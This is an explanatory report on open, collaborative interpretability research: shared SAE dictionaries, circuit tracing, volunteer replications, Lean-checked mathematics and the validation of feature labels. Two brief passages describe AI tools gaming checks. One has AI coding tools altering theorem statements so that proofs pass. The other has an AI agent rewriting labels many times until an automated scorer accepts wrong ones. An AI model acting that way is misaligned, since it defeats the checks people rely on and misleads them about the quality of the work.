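Neuronpedia's newer tools go beyond feature dictionaries. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models, which users can search for heads with a known function, such as repeating an earlier phrase. The Jacobian lens, an Anthropic method, identifies words that a model seems to be using internally but hasn't written. When someone asks the model Qwen how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens finds "spiders" before Qwen answers. In July 2026 Neuronpedia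 offered lenses for 36 models and asked readers to contribute more, particularly for larger models. The site also runs Interpretability Explorer, a map of tools, papers and replications that anyone can add to.

The circuit-tracer library, written by Hanna and colleagues, made circuit analysis much easier to take up. Earlier open-source software for finding circuits handled models of up to two billion weights, and users had to build a dataset for each behaviour they studied. Circuit-tracer works from a single prompt, on models of up to 14 billion weights. People without suitable hardware can use it through Neuronpedia. A newer version works with almost any open-weight language model once the user has written a short description of the model's layout (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*).

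The Dallas diagram could not show why information moved from one word to another. OpenMOSS, an outside group at Fudan University, has since extended the original method with components that represent attention. Its diagrams show which features cause the model to attend from one position to an earlier one. Neuronpedia offers these diagrams for one small Qwen model.

Hanna and colleagues left dictionary training out of circuit-tracer, partly because it takes so much computing. Users therefore depend on dictionaries that others have made. The Gemma diagrams in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), for instance, apply Anthropic's method to transcoders from Gemma Scope, made by its competitor Google DeepMind. Gemma Scope 2, which Neuronpedia began hosting in January 2026, has more than 64 million features for ten Gemma 3 models.

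A dictionary is of little use to someone who cannot run the model it belongs to. Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion weights, which need about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, far more than the graphics card in a home computer can hold. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large models loaded on shared servers. Researchers use its library, nnsight, to write experiments on an ordinary computer, such as one that suppresses certain activations in layer 20 and returns the model's answer. The servers run the experiment and send back the result. In January 2026 Neuronpedia was using nnsight for several models, including Llama 3.3 70B, but by the end of August it had replaced nnsight with its own new software for this work. Hanna and colleagues planned to let circuit-tracer users run their analyses on NDIF's servers. Without shared servers, volunteers would be limited to small models,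 whose behaviour is often less interesting.

Some of these resources are much more open to participation than others.

| Resource | Who makes it | What outsiders can add |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Nothing, though anyone can use the files |
| Anthropic's own code for viewing attention heads | Anthropic | Nothing |
| circuit-tracer | Hanna, Piotrowski and others | Code |
| SAELens, a library for training SAEs | Chanin and others | Code |
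| Neuronpedia | Decode, Lin's organisation | Dictionaries, lenses, circuit diagrams, code |
| Interpretability Explorer | Neuronpedia's editors and users | Links to tools, papers and replications |

The code in the second row is Anthropic's *headvis*, which the company published with a notice that it neither maintains the software nor accepts contributions. The release is still useful, since Neuronpedia could build its attention pages around the same tool.

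Sharing files also keeps research available when companies change their plans. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, presented a dictionary for that model, with a demonstration site and an API. Goodfire withdrew the site and the API in February 2026. Neuronpedia had been hosting the dictionary since November 2025, as it announced in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, and still lists it.

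### Eleven kinds of transcoder

Circuit tracing is the field's best example of several organisations dividing up a technical problem. Anthropic published the method in 2025, and then the non-profit EleutherAI, Goodfire and participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme each wrote their own version. In August 2025, 18 researchers from five organisations published a joint overview of circuit research that included the three groups' results.

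According to Lin, four teams shared the work of building, training and comparing eleven types of transcoder, which would have been a burden for any one team. They wanted to find out which type gives the best circuits. The simplest type predicts the output of one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts part of the output of every later MLP, so a feature that affects many layers needs to appear only once in the circuit diagram.

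Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues judged the transcoders by how much of the model's computation their features captured and how few features they needed. Cross-layer transcoders generally did best, even against simpler transcoders with the same number of weights. Some of the most useful results were negative. For example, adding a shortcut that carries information past the features made reconstruction more accurate on GPT-2 but did not improve the circuits. A group competing to reduce reconstruction error would have counted this as progress, which shows the risk of giving volunteers a proxy to improve.

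The teams also found a weakness that their methods shared. Earlier research suggests that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Circuit diagrams for addition instead show features for particular combinations of inputs, rather like a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders break up the geometry because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. The teams noticed this by comparing their diagrams with work that used another method. More teams would not have exposed it if they had all used transcoders.

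This collaboration fits the pattern of Polymath8, where a crowd successfully improved a method that somebody else had invented. Unlike that crowd, the participants here all worked at organisations with expertise in the subject. Lin mentions that Anthropic's researchers spent significant time helping the others implement the method properly. They could hardly have given that much help to a crowd of strangers on the internet.

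### From a dictionary to somebody else's finding

The work of Francesco Zaffino, a volunteer contributor to Neuronpedia, is an example of shared material leading to a result that none of its makers had planned.

Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope 2 feature dictionaries and published the files. Neuronpedia then ran the models on a large set of texts to find where each feature was active, using about 238,000 passages of 512 tokens each for one dictionary of the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 model. A language model labelled the features, and each feature got a public page.

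On 7 May 2026 Anthropic announced its natural language autoencoders and released the code and trained versions for two open-weight models, one of which was the same Gemma model. The verbalizer normally receives the activations at one position in a conversation. Lin and Chanin tried giving it a feature's pattern instead, which is possible because a pattern is a list of numbers of the same length as the activations. For some features the verbalizer wrote a sensible label, similar to the one a language model had written after reading example texts.

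They had no idea why this worked. On 17 May they described the trick on Neuronpedia's blog, recommended taking it with "a massive block of salt", and asked for someone to do proper experiments. Zaffino was already preparing a notebook, a document that combines explanation with runnable code.

By 9 June he had published a post with two extensions. He made a feature's pattern look more like ordinary activations before the verbalizer reads it, and reported that the labels then picked up fewer of the model's random quirks. He also translated features from one model into the activations of another, so that the second model's verbalizer could label them. If this works widely, researchers will not need to train a new autoencoder for every model. It may also help show whether findings carry over between models, since a translated feature that still gets a correct label probably has some counterpart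 in the second model.

This took about a month from Anthropic's announcement. Zaffino did not have to train a dictionary or an autoencoder, or get permission from Google or Anthropic. His result, a technique and some comparisons in a notebook, is a modest finding about a tool, not yet a discovery about how models work. Large teams made the materials he used, but only two people spotted the effect and one followed it up.

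### What the sharing has been worth

By 13 June 2025, about two weeks after the circuit tracer's release, people had generated almost 5,000 circuit diagrams on Neuronpedia. By early August the total had passed 7,000, so interest had fallen considerably since the launch. On one day in June, Neuronpedia also received 100,000 requests from other people's programs. These numbers don't measure research, because many of the diagrams may have come from visitors trying out the Dallas example, and a single script can send thousands of requests.

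Sharing also saves computing, but the savings are harder to add up. Looking up a neuron on Microscope saves some of the hundreds of GPU hours that OpenAI mentioned, but only for people who would otherwise have made the pictures themselves, and most visitors would not have. The clearer gain is that people can do work they could not have afforded. Better software also helps. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that Neuronpedia's new program for recording and changing activations has more than 40 times the throughput of the standard library on DeepSeek V4 Flash. On a much smaller scale, the contributor Caleb DeLeeuw trained experimental autoencoders for a small Gemma 4 model on a consumer graphics card with four gigabytes of memory.

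Replications are the best documented benefit. The groups that rebuilt Anthropic's circuit tracing reproduced many of its findings on other models, usually with some parts of the circuit missing. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examined a behaviour that others had already analysed, GPT-2's ability to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The researchers found sensible features, such as one that is active only for years ending close to 11 and favours larger numbers, but also one that favours even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The circuit they found differed somewhat from the one in the earlier analysis, perhaps because transcoders tend to learn very specific features.

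Individuals have also replicated work. *JLence*, a public software project, contains a version of the Jacobian lens. Its developer wrote it from Anthropic's description, before any official code was available, and ran it on a Mac with four small models. Andy Arditi and a colleague named Chen reproduced a result about "misaligned persona" features in Qwen and Llama models. Andy Xu trained a natural language autoencoder for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Neuronpedia's staff found that it worked surprisingly well for simple concepts, but they could not get it to show the model planning a line of poetry in advance, as larger autoencoders had done. The experiment doesn't show whether the method fails at that size or the small model doesn't plan.

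Most of these reports come from people who build the tools or are enthusiastic about them, and newsletters are more likely to feature successful replications than failed ones. The reports are decent evidence that the methods can be reused, but weaker evidence that the original explanations are right.

Sharing has exposed some errors. When Lin tested the new program, he compared its output with that of other interpretability software on more than 50 models, found several cases where the other software was wrong, and helped fix them. A wrong activation can distort every later step of a study without anybody noticing, but Lin doesn't say how many errors there were or whether they had affected published results. Outsiders have also challenged whole methods. Using their AxBench benchmark, Stanford researchers found that even simple techniques steered language models better than sparse autoencoders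 did. Neuronpedia hosts the concepts from AxBench.

There is only anecdotal evidence that sharing has led to discoveries that would not have happened otherwise. Circuit-Diff and Zaffino's experiments both rely on other people's dictionaries and would have been much harder without them. Counting the papers that use Gemma Scope would not settle the question, because some of the researchers could have trained their own dictionaries and others might have studied something equally useful instead.

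The number of contributors is also fairly small. Between April and July 2026, Neuronpedia's newsletters credited about fifteen outsiders by name for tools, replications, dictionaries or code. The true number is higher, since the newsletters mention only some of the work, but fifteen is closer to the 23 people who made notable contributions to the first Polymath project than to the thousands who lent their computers to the search for primes. Most of the fifteen worked alone or in pairs on projects they chose themselves, and used the shared tools without needing to coordinate with one another.

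## How contributions are checked

Fifteen people who use each other's tools can check one another's work informally. A large project of strangers can't rely on that, because nobody knows who is careful and nobody has time to read everything. In the Polymath projects, human moderators read the contributions. In September 2024 Terence Tao launched a mathematical project that was far too big for moderators to check, and its participants used a computer program to check the proofs.

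### Twenty-two million implications

The Equational Theories Project is about magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into an element of the set. Whole numbers with addition form a magma, and so does any multiplication table filled in at random. A law is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, or the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z.

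There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, the participants wanted to know whether the first implies the second, meaning that every magma satisfying the first also satisfies the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

A mathematician proves an implication by using substitution to rewrite one equation into the other. A single magma that satisfies the first law but breaks the second is enough to refute it. For example, let x ◇ y be the distance between two whole numbers, |x − y|. This operation is commutative, but it isn't associative, because 1 ◇ (2 ◇ 3) is 0 and (1 ◇ 2) ◇ 3 is 2. The commutative law therefore does not imply the associative law, which answers one of the 22 million questions.

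Many answers follow from others. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and reversing the order of every operation turns one implication into another. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10,657 proofs and 586,925 refutations were enough to settle every implication. Computers did most of this work. They tried all roughly 4.3 billion magmas with two to four elements, which refuted nearly all the false implications, while theorem-proving programs found proofs of the true ones. About two dozen refutations needed delicate constructions. The hardest, showing that law 1729 does not imply law 817, took several people several months and just over 4,000 lines of code. The participants finished on 14 April 2025. About 37% of the implications are true.

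More than fifty people contributed, and they wrote their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. A contribution went through five steps:

1. An organiser posted a task on GitHub, a site for shared software projects, often after a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum.
2. A contributor claimed the task by commenting on it. A script made sure that only one person held each task.
3. The contributor wrote the proof and submitted it as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's files.
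4. A server compiled the project, so that Lean checked every step of the proof. Two further programs then rechecked the result in case somebody had found a way around Lean's own check.
5. A maintainer reviewed the change and merged it.

The maintainer didn't need to know the contributor or follow every step of the argument. Proofs by professors, students and AI systems all had to pass the same test. Other large projects have copied the system, including one translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Other mathematicians can reuse the results directly. For example, *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) imports the project's Lean files.

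Lean also exposes mistakes that people have missed. Petracci, a participant who wrote his master's thesis about the project, found errors in an informal proof that law 1516 does not imply law 255 when he translated it into Lean.

### What Lean leaves unchecked

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file. If someone misplaces a bracket when typing in a law, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Only a person can compare the statement with what the mathematicians meant. This check matters more when contributors use AI coding tools, which can change a definition or a theorem as well as its proof.

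Maintainers also have to watch for shortcuts. Lean lets users add assumptions, and anything can be proved from assumptions that contradict each other, so the project allowed only a short list of assumptions. It also banned the command native_decide. Lean proofs are normally checked by its kernel, a small and heavily tested component, but native_decide makes a proof depend on Lean's large compiler as well.

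The scripts around Lean are another weak point. A program outside Lean extends the 600,000 or so checked results to all 22 million. Bolan and colleagues warn that a simple indexing error in such a script could mislead contributors without Lean detecting it.

The project had an error of this kind. A script counted how many implications the smallest magmas refute, but its table had an extra row and column at each end, for laws that don't exist. Le Floch (2025), in *Counting refutations by tiny magmas*, noticed that his own program gave slightly lower numbers. The script had counted 12,567,055 refutations by two-element magmas, but the correct number was 12,560,783. He asked for an independent check, and another participant confirmed his numbers by brute force.

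The error affected what people wrote about the theorems, but none of the theorems was wrong. Le Floch's corrected figures add up to 13,753,982 refutations by magmas of up to four elements. The project's report, dated December 2025, gives 13,632,566, although its breakdown by size adds up to 13,760,346. Even a project with machine-checked proofs can publish a wrong total, because nobody formalises the text that reports it.

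The participants later added a second goal, to answer the same questions for finite magmas only, and one case and its mirror image are still open. They don't know whether law 677, x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)), implies law 255, x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x, for finite magmas. For infinite magmas it doesn't. Tao (2024), in *FINITE*, opened a discussion of the finite case in December 2024, and within three days the participants had shown that a finite magma that satisfies law 677 also satisfies law 255 exactly when, for every x, some y gives y ◇ x = x. To settle the case, they need to find a finite magma that satisfies law 677 and where this fails for some x, or prove that none exists.

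By January 2026, participants in the Equational Theories Project had built finite magmas satisfying law 677 in about 40 sizes up to 100, and none was a counterexample. Discussion continued in February, and *Equation 677*, a chapter of the project's online notes, still posed the question in June. Although Lean cannot find the answer, everyone can see exactly which question remains open.

### Why interpretability has no Lean

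Lean requires an exact statement, and a proof then establishes it for every case. The label "This feature stands for Dallas" is not exact, because it leaves open whether the feature should be active for the television series, a misspelling, or a question whose answer is Dallas. A volunteer could make the label more precise, but it would still be a claim about all possible texts based on a few thousand.

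A server can automatically check some parts of an interpretability result, but not the interpretation itself. It can rerun the model and confirm that a feature had a certain activation on a certain token, or that suppressing the Texas features lowered the probability of "Austin" by a certain amount. A collaboration should run all of these checks before a person looks at the contribution.

Researchers also have no known correct answers to check their results against. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) points out that when an SAE produces a list of features, nobody can tell whether they are real units of the model's computation or products of the method. The model's architecture doesn't help much because, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, attention heads respond to several unrelated things, just as neurons do, and some representations seem to extend across several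 layers.

In October 2026 Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing and separated four claims that are easy to confuse:

- The method recovers a structure that is known to be there.
- A label correctly predicts how a feature behaves.
- An explanation describes a computation that the model really uses.
- A feature is useful for some task.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. For example, a feature might help to steer a model even if its label is wrong. The checks that interpretability researchers use in place of a proof assistant like Lean each test one or two of these claims.

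### Scoring a label

The usual test of a label checks how well it predicts activations. A language model reads the label and a set of texts, and predicts how active the feature will be on each. A program then compares the predictions with the real activations. A common measure is the correlation coefficient:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the real activation on text $i$, $c_i$ is the predicted activation, and $N$ is the number of texts. $\mu_a$ and $\mu_c$ are the averages of the real and predicted activations, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are their standard deviations, which measure how widely the values vary. A score of 1 means the activations and predictions rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

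Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use simpler tests. In "detection", the language model only has to pick out the texts that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it receives texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), the most common way to check a neuron's label with human raters is to show them the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask whether the label fits. This test is too easy to pass, because if a neuron is active only for dogs, the label "animals" still fits every example. Measuring the correlation between predicted and actual activity penalises that label, because it wrongly predicts activity for cats and horses.

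A label can also accurately describe the texts that activate a feature even though the feature stays inactive on similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this on a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it, asked a language model to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. They found 1,347 features with an automated label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

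Human judges rated 79% of the missed texts "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that activated the feature, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the misses. Features in larger dictionaries missed more texts on average. Tian and colleagues had excluded almost four-fifths of the features they sampled, many for being too rare, so the result may not hold for rare features. But the problem could be serious in practice, because someone who relies on a well-labelled "harmful requests" feature might not realise that it does not activate on many harmful requests.

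### Cheaper and better human ratings

Language models do most of this scoring, but people can check them. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to do this for vision models. The researchers asked paid online workers which images contained the concept in a label, then calculated the correlation between the workers' answers and the neuron's activations. Having three workers look at each of 50,000 images would cost about $600 per label.

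Oikarinen and colleagues first reduced the number of images they needed by changing how they chose them. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample may contain no lizards and be useless for testing the label "lizard". They used SigLIP, an inexpensive model that matches images with text, to guess which images showed the concept. They then sampled more heavily from images where the guess and the activation suggested an informative answer, and gave those images less weight in the calculation to correct for the uneven sampling. This method reached similar accuracy with about a thirtieth of the images.

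The other saving came from how they combined the answers. In a trial with easy concepts, workers were wrong 13% of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of images and one worker reports seeing it. Bayes's rule gives

$$\frac{0.87 \times 0.01}{0.87 \times 0.01 + 0.13 \times 0.99} \approx 0.06,$$

so the concept is probably not there. A second yes raises the probability to 31%, and a third to 75%. Replacing the flat 1% with SigLIP's estimate for the particular image cut the number of answers needed by another factor of about five. Together the two methods reduced the estimated cost of the main study from $108,000 to $720.

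The study compared five ways of labelling neurons, using 100 neurons from each of two models, 90 images per label and two workers per image. Labels from the best method, Linear Explanations, predicted activations only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.16 for the next best method.

SigLIP helped choose the images and interpret the workers' answers in this study, and the winning method had also used it to find labels. The winner still came first when Oikarinen and colleagues used the flat 1% instead of SigLIP's estimates, so the main result doesn't depend on those estimates. But a collaboration should be careful about letting the same model write the labels and help judge them. The workers weren't experts, and the evaluation tests only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output.

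The combination rule may be the most useful part for volunteers, because it shows how many times a rare concept needs to be checked. The rule assumes that people make mistakes independently, so a third yes adds very little if an ambiguous label misleads everyone in the same way.

### Intervening on a feature

Steering, as in the Dallas experiment, tests what a feature does to the output, but the SAE itself can distort the result. Its reconstruction is never perfect, so replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction changes the output even if nobody has edited a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the part that the SAE failed to reproduce and adding only the intended change:

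$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $z$ the feature values and $D$ the decoder, as in the SAE's training objective, and $z'$ is the edited feature values. If $z'$ equals $z$, the activations stay the same. Researchers also need to make edits of the same size to other features, since a large enough edit in almost any direction might change the answer.

Even a well-controlled edit can mislead. The survey discusses a counterexample that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024, which can be illustrated with two numbers. The first tracks the concept but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is normally zero. The pair is (1, 0) on one prompt and (−1, 0) on another. A researcher suspects that the model stores the concept along the diagonal direction (1, 1), and copies the value along it from the second prompt into the first. This changes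 the pair from (1, 0) to (0, −1). Because the second number is no longer zero, the answer changes and the experiment looks like a success, even though the change came through a route that the model had not been using.

A test that removes features can also miss ones the model normally uses. If the model has two routes to the same answer, removing the features on one may change nothing.

For a whole circuit, researchers often calculate two ratios:

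$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}$$

$P_{\text{full}}$ is the probability that the intact model gives to the answer. $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability when only the circuit's components are active, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability when everything except the circuit is active. Ideally $F$ is 1 and $C$ is 0. Korznikov and colleagues found an 11-neuron circuit in a small model that completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". Its $F$ was 0.95, so the circuit reproduced the answer almost alone. But its $C$ was 0.2. The model still gave "eat" a fifth of the original probability without the circuit, so some other route must have contributed. A project that required only a high $F$ from volunteers would miss that route.

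### New random seeds

SAE training starts from random numbers, set by a "seed". If features are really in the model, training again with a different seed ought to find them again. To compare two dictionaries, researchers can take each feature in the first, find the most similar feature in the second, and average the similarities:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

The $u_i$ are the $N$ features of the first dictionary and the $r_j$ are those of the second. The cosine is 1 when two features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

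*Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, a 2025 study cited in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), states its result in its title. A volunteer's finding may therefore depend partly on which training run produced the dictionary. Organisers could ask for at least two runs before accepting a finding about a feature, and volunteers could easily split up the reruns.

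Features that recur across training runs are more credible, but Lamsiyah and colleagues note that recurrence doesn't validate their meaning. Every run uses the same training objective, so a distortion that the objective rewards will probably recur too.

### Untrained networks

An interpretability method should find more in a trained model than in one with random weights, which has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

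They compared each trained model with three random versions: the model before training, a copy with all the trained weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, and a copy with the same replacement except that it kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input and output. As a control, they gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, so there was nothing consistent to find. For each version, they trained SAEs on 100 million tokens, sampled 100 features per SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B write the labels and take the fuzzing test. The score was the probability of ranking a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

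For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the control scored near 0.5. Several other common measures, such as how well the SAE reconstructed the activations, also did not clearly separate the trained models from the random ones.

The labels may still have been right, because a random network passes on information about which word it received. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only for "watermelon", and a language model can label it correctly. The features did differ in later layers, where those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

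The result depends on the setting. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier studies had found clear differences for one-layer language models and for models of chess. The result is still a strong argument for including a random control in any shared protocol. Adding one takes roughly as much work as training and scoring a second SAE, and volunteers could then report how much better the trained model did, instead of a raw score.

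### Models with known parts

Another way to get an answer key is to build a model whose parts are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each layer's MLP has 8,192 neurons, and the model sets all but the eight most active to zero. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known patterns, the kind of structure that SAEs and transcoders are supposed to find.

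The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer and measured how closely the results matched the real neurons, using the same average of best matches as for comparing seeds. The SAE scored 0.465 and the transcoder 0.709. The ranking held when they varied the number of active features and the type of SAE, with three seeds each. This supports using transcoders to trace circuits, though 0.709 is well short of full recovery. The researchers could also set the dictionary size and the number of active features to the right values, an advantage neither method would have on an ordinary model.

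Such settings can matter a great deal. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 artificial features in which one type of SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 active at a time, but only 23.4% when it kept 50.

These tests are limited because they use unusual models. Korznikov and colleagues built theirs to be sparse, as SAEs assume models to be, so a method could do well on it and badly on an ordinary model. The answer key is also more reliable about which neurons were active than about what they mean. To check the meanings, the researchers used an automated label test, in which the neurons scored 0.866 against 0.5 for guessing, and inspected 20 neurons by hand. A method that fails on such an easy model probably shouldn't be the basis of a large volunteer project, but passing is much weaker evidence that a method is suitable.

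### Whether features are units at all

All this checking assumes there is a definite set of features to be right or wrong about. Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the model's "true features". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones).

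"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether SAE dictionaries are complete. It used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If adding a feature made the smaller SAE's reconstruction more accurate, the feature supplied information that the SAE lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the feature duplicated information already there. Many features of both kinds turned up. In the dictionary of 1,536, 657 features had no close match in the dictionary of 768, including one that was active for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and results for two Gemma dictionaries were consistent with this.

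The larger SAEs had a different problem. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and needs only one. Because training rewards SAEs for using few features at a time, it favours the nine combinations over the six separate colours and shapes.

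To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE to rebuild each of the first SAE's 49,152 features from a dictionary of only 2,304 entries, using about four entries for each. A feature for Albert Einstein split into scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. They tested the pieces by giving GPT-4o-mini their descriptions and asking it to choose the original feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

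The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is strong. The evidence that features split is weaker, because the second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the features it was reconstructing, and the study covered only two small models and no very large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist and might be found by another method. The argument has continued, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) reports hidden redundancy in SAE features and features with several meanings.

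Leask and colleagues agree that SAEs can be useful without finding the true units, and suggest trying several dictionary sizes for each task. But that usefulness has to be compared with what simpler tools can do. On a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, the survey reports a score of 42.3 for steering with SAE features and 84.5 for a similar method applied directly to the activations. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

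This dispute affects how a collaboration can divide the work. The Equational Theories Project could hand out tasks because everyone agreed on the list of 4,694 laws. In interpretability, the list of features to label depends on the dictionary. Two volunteers using different dictionaries may label the same activations "Einstein" and "scientist" plus "Germany", and neither is wrong. A shared database therefore has to record which dictionary each label belongs to, and contributors can't treat a complete set of labels as a complete account of the model.

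It also helps to ask for different evidence for different claims. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose standards along these lines:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The label is right | It fits selected active examples | It predicts activity on new texts, including near misses, and doesn't fit similar features equally well |
| The feature predicts something | It correlates with the outcome in the training data | It works on new data against a fair baseline, with checks for leaked answers |
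| The model uses the feature in this way | Steering it changes the output | The effect survives controls for reconstruction error, and researchers have tested other possible routes |
| The feature is useful for control | A few examples work | It beats simpler methods, and researchers have measured side effects |

### When everyone uses the same scorer

Suppose volunteers submit 100,000 labels and 20% of them are wrong. An automated scorer accepts 95% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 76,000 correct labels and 6,000 wrong ones, so 7.3% of the accepted labels are wrong. It also rejects 4,000 correct labels.

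A second test can greatly reduce the share of wrong labels if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If it has the same error rates, 72,200 right labels and 1,800 wrong ones pass both tests, so 2.4% of the labels that pass are wrong. A third independent test with the same error rates lowers this to 0.8%.

If all contributors use the same scorer, they gain nothing from repeating the test. Suppose the scorer uses only the most active texts, and 6,000 labels are wrong in ways those texts don't reveal. Those labels will pass every time, so the database might show three confirmations for every label even though 7.3% of the labels are wrong.

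The problem gets worse if contributors can see the score and try again. Suppose they rewrite each rejected label until the scorer accepts it, up to five attempts in total. Assume that rewriting never corrects a wrong label, and that each new version of a wrong label has a 30% chance of passing. The chance of a wrong label passing at least once is then $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. Nearly all of the 80,000 right labels pass, but so do about 16,600 wrong ones. Wrong labels then make up 17% of the database, close to the 20% before any checking. Real contributors would correct some labels as they rewrote them, but an AI agent told to maximise the score could make far more than five attempts.

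The organisers couldn't detect this from the scores, which would all look good, but they could have people check a random sample of accepted labels with a different method. In the original example, a sample of 500 would contain about 37 wrong labels and give the error rate to within roughly 2.3 percentage points. At the 72 cents per label that Oikarinen and colleagues paid for vision neurons, this would cost $360, compared with about $59,000 for checking all 82,000 labels. The checkers should use texts that the contributors haven't seen, so that nobody can adjust a label to fit them.

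## Early data release and credit

Researchers can rerun and spot-check each other's work only if they publish their dictionaries, labels and failed attempts while others can still use them. A collaboration gains most when everybody does this at once. But universities tend to hire and promote researchers who publish a finding first, and anyone who shares data early gives a competitor a chance to publish first.

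A made-up example shows why goodwill may not be enough. Suppose ten groups each have a dataset that would be worth one unit to each of the other nine, and that a group loses three units by releasing its data because it gives up chances to publish first. If all ten release their data, each group gains nine units and loses three, for a net gain of six. But a group that keeps its own data while the others release theirs gains all nine. Withholding is the better choice for each group whatever the others do, yet if they all withhold, they all get nothing. Somebody has to penalise withholding or reduce the loss from releasing, and genomics has tried both.

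### The Bermuda Principles

The Human Genome Project was an international public effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA. Before it began, a successful biomedical researcher "held onto their own data as long as they could", as David Haussler recalls in UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*.

In February 1996 the project's scientists and funders agreed on a different rule at a meeting in Bermuda. According to the summary in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*, all human sequence from large publicly funded centres should be free and in the public domain. The centres would release assemblies, stretches of sequence pieced together from shorter readings, as soon as possible. Some would automatically release every assembly longer than 1,000 bases (letters of the DNA code) each day. The participants wanted to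 stop the centres from using their head start to control what others could do with the genome.

Daily release left the centres little time to study their data in private, but in return they kept the right to publish the first description and analysis of their complete datasets. They could also register the regions they intended to sequence, so that others would know to work elsewhere. A second meeting, in 1997, limited each claim to a year. It also capped a centre's total claims at about three times the amount of sequence it had released in the preceding year, so a centre had to release data to claim more.

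Germany and Japan did not formally adopt the principles. Project leaders in the United States sent letters warning that anyone who did not comply would lose their place in the consortium. The threat was probably credible because the funders who supported daily release were paying for over 90% of the initial sequencing. Participants followed the principles even though nobody could monitor compliance closely.

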